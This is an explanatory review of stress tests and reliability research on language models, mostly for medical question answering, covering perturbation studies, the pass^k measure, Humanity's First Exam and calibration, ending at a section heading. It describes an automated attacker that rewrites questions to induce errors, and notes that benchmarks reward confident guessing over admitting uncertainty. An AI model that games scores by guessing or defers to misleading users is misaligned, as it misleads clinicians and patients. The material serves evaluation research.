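*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports six stress tests on medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. Five altered the questions, and the sixth examined the models' reasoning. The first used questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*. The next three used 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20% on average. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

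| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture (743 *NEJM* questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the picture (1,141 *JAMA* questions) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the picture (175 that need it) | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, with the picture | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Shuffle the options, without the picture | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Swap in four irrelevant wrong options, with the picture | 66.3% | 90.9% |
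| Swap in four irrelevant wrong options, without the picture | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Replace the picture so that another option is right (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 scored 37.7% on the 175 questions without the pictures, although guessing would have scored about 20%. Its score fell to 20% when irrelevant options replaced the usual wrong ones. So either the usual options hinted at the answer, or the model recognised them from a published copy of the question. In either case, part of its original score came from something other than reading the picture. GPT-4o had the lowest score without pictures, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which a clinic would probably prefer to guessing.

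Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but their shuffling test is weak evidence for this. After the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without the picture and 8 more right with it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the gain may be random variation, but interpret the loss as a sign that models rely on the position of the options. The two changes are too similar in size to treat so differently. With the picture, as a doctor would see the question, four of the five models did slightly better after the shuffle. Some individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right.

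Replacing the picture is the most informative of these tests, because it changes the right answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini lost between 24 and 34 points, while GPT-4o gained 5, from only 36.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate particular pictures with particular answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 still got 51.7% of the changed questions right, far more than it would by guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers had been right for the original pictures, because a model that simply couldn't read the new ones would spread its mistakes over the other options too.

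### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the right choice, which left 68 questions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
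|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

According to Bedi and colleagues, a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score because the medicine had not changed, but the alteration did change the task. A candidate can often answer the original question by recognising the best treatment listed. To answer the altered version, the candidate has to be confident enough to reject every listed treatment, including one that may be a reasonable second choice. Medical exams often ask for the "most appropriate" step, which encourages people to settle for the best option listed.

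Still, drops of 26 to 38 points are large, and they matter to a clinic whose staff might ask a model to choose between two treatments when neither is suitable. The figures for the two reasoning models are less certain. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, and its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. (All the published intervals are whole multiples of 1/74, so they appear to come from a set of 74 questions rather than 68.)

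### Searching for a failure in MedQA

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models ordinary MedQA questions, and the median accuracy was 86%. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80%. The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and used an automated attacker to alter them. Its six tools included inverting the question, adding more wrong options, padding the case with a distracting story and planting a misleading hint. For up to five rounds, the attacker read the model's replies and chose or combined tools to cause a mistake. The median model ended up getting 94% of these questions wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

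The 94% comes from a search for alterations that cause mistakes, so it doesn't mean that a model with a score of 86% gets only a few questions right in practice. If each alteration had a 10% chance of causing a mistake and the attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. To reach 94%, each attempt would need about a 43% chance of success. The real attempts weren't independent, because the attacker learned from each reply, but the calculation suggests that many single alterations worked and that persistence alone doesn't explain the result.

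Some of the tools also change the right answer. Inverting a question, the most effective of the six, does so by design. The 94% therefore includes both failures to ignore a distraction and failures to notice that the right answer has changed. Pan and colleagues ran a similar attack on open-ended health questions, using only the tools for distraction, misleading hints and physiologically impossible details. The six best models failed about 76% of the time.

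A nurse at the clinic won't try five misleading versions of a question in a row, but a worried patient who keeps returning to a wrong theory might do something fairly similar. The clinic should therefore learn from the types of failure found, even if it can't use the percentage.

### Cases retold as a patient would tell them

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested models on questions closer to ordinary use. Clinicians wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change. Each case had a clean version that listed the facts in medical language. The altered version included irrelevant detail, used everyday wording, expressed strong emotion, jumbled the order of events, gave a patient's account that conflicted with the findings, or described a different kind of patient. In one case, a man mentions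 sudden chest pain only after complaining about his hair loss and a scraped knee.

The four largest models each correctly identified the most urgent problem in 39 of the 40 clean cases, and they gave the same answer in 37 of those 39 when the cases were retold in everyday wording. They did worse on cases with conflicting accounts.

| Model | Right on clean version | Lost | Gained | Right on altered version | Flip rate |
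|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 15.0% |

Shen and colleagues single out GPT-5 for its flip rate and suggest that training it to be agreeable made it defer to patients. However, GPT-5 lost nine correct answers and gained five. If a model had a 33 in 40 chance of getting each case right, it would lose about six answers and gain about six when rerun on the same cases. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur by chance about 42% of the time. They report no rerun of the clean cases, and their temperature setting of zero doesn't rule out variation between runs. Qwen3-Max had a lower flip rate than GPT-5 but a larger net loss, and DeepSeek did better on the altered cases than on the clean ones.

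Besides adding noise, the altered versions can remove useful information. In the paper's example of a conflicting account, the clean text describes a patient's blurred vision and itching as suspected complications of diabetes. In the altered text, the patient mentions the symptoms and wonders whether they are due to age. The clean version gives the model part of the diagnosis, so some of the losses probably come from missing information. The comparison is still a fair test of readiness for a clinic, where nobody will have labelled the symptoms, but it is a poor way to find out whether distraction causes errors.

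A low flip rate doesn't necessarily show that a model is reliable either. Shen and colleagues argue that a compressed version of Qwen3 seemed stable only because it extracted too little information to detect the conflict. This is possible, but the model was right on 38 of the clean cases and 37 of the altered ones, which is hard to reconcile with their view that its judgments were "absent". Their separate index of information extraction doesn't resolve this, because several published values exceed 3.3, the maximum under their stated formula.

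Changing the patient's background causes similar problems. Purkayastha and colleagues added an opening sentence stating the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions and found that 20.3% of the answers changed. But the added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the original question didn't open with an age, even if the case was about a newborn. Some answers may have changed because the case no longer made sense, rather than because of race or sex.

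### StabilityBench

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to other subjects by turning single questions into short conversations. It used OpenAI's HealthBench, two mathematics benchmarks, and StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. For HealthBench and StrongReject, it simulated users who differed in first language, education, insurance and politeness. It also used "baits": a wrong answer proposed by the user, a false statement planted before the question, the reply "Are you sure?", and related but unhelpful information.

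The "degradation rate" is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, while the "flip rate" includes changes in both directions. Every model family had degradation rates above 15% for all four baits. On HealthBench, unhelpful information had the strongest effect, at 27.2%. The simulated users produced rates of more than 17% on HealthBench and up to 12.5% on StrongReject.

It is hard to tell how much of this the conversations caused. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, and the paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same. Kondrup and colleagues ran everything five times, so comparing the runs of the original questions would have measured this. On HealthBench, a language model also graded the answers, and its grades may vary too.

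At least one bait makes the problem contradictory, by adding "Note: the area is 0" before a geometry problem about an area. A model that accepts the note is too trusting, but it may still be able to solve geometry problems. GPT-4o mini, which checked whether the altered questions preserved the original task, approved at least 93% of them on the other three benchmarks but only 35% on StrongReject. The researchers attribute some of that gap to the checker refusing to handle harmful requests. Until someone checks those questions properly, the StrongReject results deserve little weight.

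### Would doctors pass the same tests?

Clinicians selected the picture questions for Gu and colleagues, verified the altered options for Bedi and colleagues, and wrote the cases for Shen and colleagues. Doctors did not answer the altered questions in any of the three studies, and the study by Bedi and colleagues had no human participants.

The missing comparison with doctors matters if the claim is that models match patterns while doctors understand medicine. Doctors might also lose points when the right option is removed or when a patient confidently denies drinking. If they lost 20 points where a model lost 26, the test would be weak evidence of a weakness specific to models, but the case against models would be much stronger if doctors lost only 2.

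For the clinic, a drop in the score is a problem even if doctors would show the same drop, because it wants to know whether the 90% will hold for questions as its staff ask them. It could find out by taking a random sample of real questions in the staff's own words, writing a tidy version of each, and running both versions at least twice. The reruns would show how much of any difference is due to the wording.

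### Are newer reasoning models less affected?

Reasoning models did better in several of these tests. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost at least 26. In Pan and colleagues' tests, o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all stayed above 90% after the misleading instruction about multiple correct options, while some other models lost more than 35 points. Ramanujan Machine's page on ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, also describes leading models as resilient to small changes.

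One explanation is that models become consistent at a task as they master it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on six benchmarks, presenting each question in 24 ways. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer all 24 times. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, their answers stayed the same for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If mistakes had occurred at random, the figure would have been between 33% and 54%.

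Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers can pay less attention to robustness because it will improve along with accuracy. Their random baseline treats every question as equally hard, so any model that finds some questions easier than others will beat it. Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ a lot in robustness. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, though their accuracy differed by only one point. Even on the easy film reviews, some models changed their answer at least once on almost a fifth of the items.

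Reasoning models are also sensitive to changes in the question. GPT-5 lost 32 points and o3 lost 24 when Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures, though stronger models have since superseded both. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, was still the most sensitive of the three models to rewording, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 points. Its results changed on only 2.7% of items when the researchers repeated the same request, so its consistency on repeated requests did not show that it could handle rewording.

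## How consistently does a model answer the same question correctly?

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, so testers sometimes ask every question several times. They then have to decide whether to count a question as solved if any answer is right or only if all of them are.

### Any success or every success

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of getting an item right on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

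pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that it succeeds every time is

pass^k = p^k

If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly on each try, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent tries is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. Both equal p when k is 1. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is exactly 0 or 1. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the measure for each item and average the results, so two models with the same average accuracy can get very different scores if their values of p are spread differently across items.

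| | Erratic model: 90% chance on every item | Fixed model: always right on 90% of items, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |

These are the two extremes. Any other model that averages 90% has a pass^4 somewhere between 65.6% and 90%.

If a nurse at the clinic asks the erratic model a question twice, both answers will be right 81% of the time, one will be right 18% of the time, and both will be wrong 1% of the time. The fixed model repeats its mistakes, and she may take the repetition as confirmation. Her best protection is to learn which questions that model gets wrong, which she can do only if those questions have something recognisable in common.

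Taking a majority vote over repeated answers helps only with erratic mistakes. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right each time it answers a question, the majority of three answers is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and the majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. A model that always misses the same 10% of questions stays at 90%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. If it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time. Voting also requires short answers that can be compared, such as a dose, so it doesn't work for longer texts such as discharge summaries.

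A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is useful to people who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate four programs and keep one that passes. A clinic usually has no such check, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, is closer to what it needs.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 short prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as one asking for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four: an original "seed" and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the exact thing to look for. About 58% of the prompts include an image. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI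 and Anthropic each answered every prompt six times without tools, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers against a key.

The pass^4 estimate for a single prompt is the share of all possible sets of four answers, out of the six, that contain no mistake. If one of the six answers is wrong, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no mistake, which gives 33%. If two are wrong, only 1 of the 15 does. Family pass^4, the main measure, multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family. It is therefore the estimated chance that all 16 answers are right, four to each prompt, and should be compared with p^16 rather than p^4. The last column below shows that comparison, using each model's pass@1 as p.

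| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | p^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
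| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models average 85.8% on family pass^4, although they get 96% to 98% of single answers right. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over all the prompts, the average would have been about 60%. (Comparing 85.8% with p^4, which is about 88%, would give the false impression that the mistakes were random.)

GPT-6.2 Astra gets almost the same prompts right and wrong each time. It fails about eleven prompts nearly every time and rarely fails the rest, so its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are within half a point of one another. Asking it again after a wrong answer would rarely help. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is much less consistent, and a second try often gets the right answer. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts that a model failed six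 times out of six, and the rest to prompts it sometimes got right.

Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Do the models lack the ability or fail to use it?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of underlying capability. Their evidence is family pass@4, which is at least 99.3% for each of the top twelve models. But a model gets credit on this measure if any one of its 16 answers across four prompts is right. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% even though it never solves some prompts. A model guessing at random among four options would score about 99%, because its chance of missing all 16 times is about 1% (0.75^16). Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a capability, but few would say that one right answer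 in 16 is enough.

The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, whereas a model that lacked a skill, such as counting overlapping objects, should fail all four prompts that require it. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six tries. So most failures are specific to a particular question rather than a whole kind of task, much as with reworded exam questions.

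Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant at least once, with 78 failures in 108 tries across all the models. The other three prompts together had 11 failures. The researchers had checked that variant for ambiguity and found none, but something about it is evidently harder for models. Asking a second company's model would probably not have helped.

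### Where the mistakes come from

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second AI judge put the share at 72%. The figure describes weak models more than strong ones because, going by the published error rates, the six lowest-ranked models produced about two-thirds of all the wrong answers and the top five about 9%. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost equally well on vision (90.2%) and on reasoning and language (88.9%, or 16 of 18 families).

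Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A clinic could therefore pay for more reasoning to get more consistent answers to written questions, but it shouldn't expect the same improvement with photographs.

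In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. Small models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

### A collection of known weak spots

The researchers designed the exam to find failures. They took its categories from mistakes people had shared on social media. A seed had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries, and it had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. When the team later cut every family from five prompts to four, it generally dropped a variant with a fault or, if there was none, the variant that was easiest for the models.

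A 97.8% score on such a collection doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra gets ordinary questions wrong. Its accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher, because the team removed every question that the earlier models always got right. The filter can still keep easy questions, since a question that all five models answer correctly 98% of the time has about a one in three chance of producing a mistake in 20 tries. Also, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so nobody chose the prompts to make those models in particular fail. Future versions may select for failure too. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for more everyday questions that current models get wrong.

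The comparison with people is weaker than the exam's name suggests. Four people attempted each seed once, without a calculator or other tools, and the team kept only seeds that at least three of them solved. Their answers to those seeds were still right only 90.8% of the time, lower than the pass@1 of the top twelve models on the full set of prompts. Nobody asked people to answer all four prompts in a family four times each. If each try had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right about 21% of the time, although human mistakes surely aren't independent either. Kelly and colleagues reply that the models' reliability gap is just as large on the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. Hard seeds are therefore unlikely to explain the models' failures, but this doesn't show that people would be more consistent.

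The results will also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't used to select prompts, had a family pass^4 of 54.2%, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 86.9%.

### The jagged frontier

People expect someone who can solve hard problems to manage easy ones, so an examiner who sees a student integrate a difficult function doesn't check whether the student can count. This expectation doesn't hold for AI. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between the tasks that models can and cannot do. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

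In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. The larger models did better overall, and better on easy items than on hard ones, but users couldn't assume that the answers to even the easiest items would be right. The newer models also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have avoided answering. All of these models are now obsolete, and today's leading models make far fewer mistakes on simple text. But users still can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra will answer an easy question correctly, since it continues to have trouble with about eleven prompts.

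Humanity's First Exam seems to show a larger mismatch. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects, where models struggled, was among the tasks people did best. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The way prompts were selected may explain part of this. If models are good at logic, an author has to write a tricky puzzle to make one fail, and a tricky puzzle will defeat more people as well. But a model might miscount the keys in a blurry picture that people can count easily. The selection could therefore produce a negative correlation even if mostly the same ordinary questions are hard for both people and models.

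Because a model can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, the clinic's staff can learn only a limited amount from trying it out. If a doctor tests it on three difficult diagnoses and it gets them all right, she has learned something about how it handles difficult diagnoses, but she still has to check whether it can read a handwritten chart.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

Consistency matters even more for agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks if small errors accumulate over many steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete just under half of its 23-step tasks (0.97^23 ≈ 0.496), assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. The actual success rate may be higher, because agents often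 notice and correct their mistakes, or lower, if an early misunderstanding makes every later step worse.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed the measure pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to help a simulated customer while following a company's rules. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

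Pass^k mixes accuracy with consistency, so an agent that fails a task every time scores zero even though it is perfectly consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues separate the two. They measure whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm those failures do. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For instance, an agent that often fails, but only by asking for help, may be safer to use than one that rarely fails but occasionally deletes a patient's record. Kelly and colleagues cite the study's finding that consistency and robustness have improved more slowly than accuracy.

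Testing an agent properly takes many runs. A model that fails one time in twenty has a 74% chance of answering correctly six times in a row, so six right answers out of six on Humanity's First Exam are modest evidence of reliability on any one prompt. A clinic would need to see 299 independent successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent mishandles a particular kind of repeat prescription less than 1% of the time.

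## Does a model's confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model signals when it is likely to be wrong. A model that sounds equally sure of all 1,000 answers gets the same score of 900 as one that flags most of its 100 mistakes as uncertain. The second would be far safer in a clinic, where staff could get a second opinion on the flagged answers. Patients similarly depend on a good doctor to refer them to a specialist when a case is beyond her knowledge, because they usually can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

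### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If it has good discrimination, it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. The three imaginary models below all get the same 900 of 1,000 questions right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
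|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% on all 1,000 (900 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Discerning | 95% on 800 (760 right), 70% on 200 (140 right) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the same 800, 95% on the same 200 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.095 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of them, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

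ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The overconfident model's ECE is 0.8 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.09. AUROC measures discrimination, and here it is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it.

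The uniform model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the staff decide which answers to check. The overconfident model is more useful despite its worse Brier score, because the staff can learn to check the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Checking those 200 answers will catch 60 of its 100 mistakes. The staff can use past results to correct miscalibrated confidence, but not to add discrimination that a model lacks.

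### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probability of each letter and treat it as the model's confidence in that option. Not all companies provide these probabilities, and they are hard to interpret for free text because the probability of one answer can be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". They also show little about the model's confidence if it reasons before answering, because once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow.

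Alternatively, the tester can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase such as "somewhat high". This method can be used with any chatbot, though models, like people, favour round numbers. A third signal is whether the model refuses to answer, and a nurse using a chatbot often sees only this one. Checking whether repeated answers agree can't replace these signals, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

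### Base models and assistants

The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested Anthropic's base models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained further as assistants. When the questions listed lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

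The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions distinguished fairly well between questions the models could and couldn't answer, even on new kinds of task, but the probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated. A model used in a clinic could have the same problem with unusual cases.

These models are long obsolete, and the public uses assistants rather than base models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU. The assistants were more accurate, averaging 73% against 68%, but worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.22 against 0.06. Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in assistants, and corrected much of it by rescaling the probabilities with a single setting. The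 same kind of correction would help the overconfident model in the table.

### Confidence changes less than accuracy does

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

The nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. A test with more of these easier questions would have shown a smaller gap or none.

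The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance therefore rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46.

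Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people have the same "hard-easy effect". Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. A noisy estimate tends to fall too near the middle, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The averages combine two different groups of models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the six others averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The correlation between confidence and the true chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. This is a good sign for newer models, but difficulty is easy to see in LifeEval because a one-year margin is obviously harder than a 20-year one, whereas a question about a rare drug interaction may look just like a question about a common one.

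### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the confidence from token probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

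Models' tendency to stand by their choices does not fully explain why they were more confident in answers shown as their own. On the main test, the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so most of the answers shown as the model's own were ones it would not have picked. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totaled between 135% and 243% for answers shown as the user's and between 198% and 315% for answers shown as the model's own. The effect also appeared on three tests without listed options.

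Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). However, three of the four options on each MMLU question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence across all answers will improve calibration on that test. The researchers saw no clear separation between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so the method may improve calibration without helping a nurse find the mistakes. If she asks "How sure are you?" straight after an answer, she will get a higher confidence figure than if she had presented the answer as her own.

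### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly from OpenAI, that benchmarks help keep models overconfident. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Base models can be expected to make some such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out. They argue that assistants still guess, rather than admit that they don't know, because of how answers are scored. When a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, any guess that has a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

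Suppose two models can each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 200 and scores 80%. The second guesses, gets about 50 of them right, and scores about 85%. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, although it gave about 150 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks. It adds that some developers also use GSM8K as a training reward. The scoring then shapes the model directly, because a reply without a number gets no reward.

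If a benchmark is used for testing and not training, it can encourage guessing only through developers who prefer whichever version of a model scores higher. This is plausible, but the argument proves only that guessing maximises the score. How much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers chasing scores is an empirical question.

### A penalty that makes silence worthwhile

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

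p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt once multiplied out, and removing it leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

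Only one of the three imaginary models with 90% accuracy scores above zero under a threshold of 0.9. The overconfident model answers everything and scores 900 − 100 × 9, or zero. The uniform model also scores zero, whether it answers every question or none. The discerning model answers only the 800 questions on which it is 95% confident and scores 760 − 40 × 9, or 400. A good score here requires both calibration and discrimination.

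Some exams for people have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to do the same, and to state in every question how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then perform best at every confidence threshold. When the threshold isn't stated, some users are better served by a model that answers only when it is confident, and others by one that guesses more often.

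*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that search documents before answering, deducted 4 points for each mistake, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80% for answering. The products' instructions did not mention the penalty or the threshold. The study therefore measured how cautious each product is by default, which is how it would behave in a clinic if nobody wrote a threshold into the instructions.

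### Results when mistakes cost points

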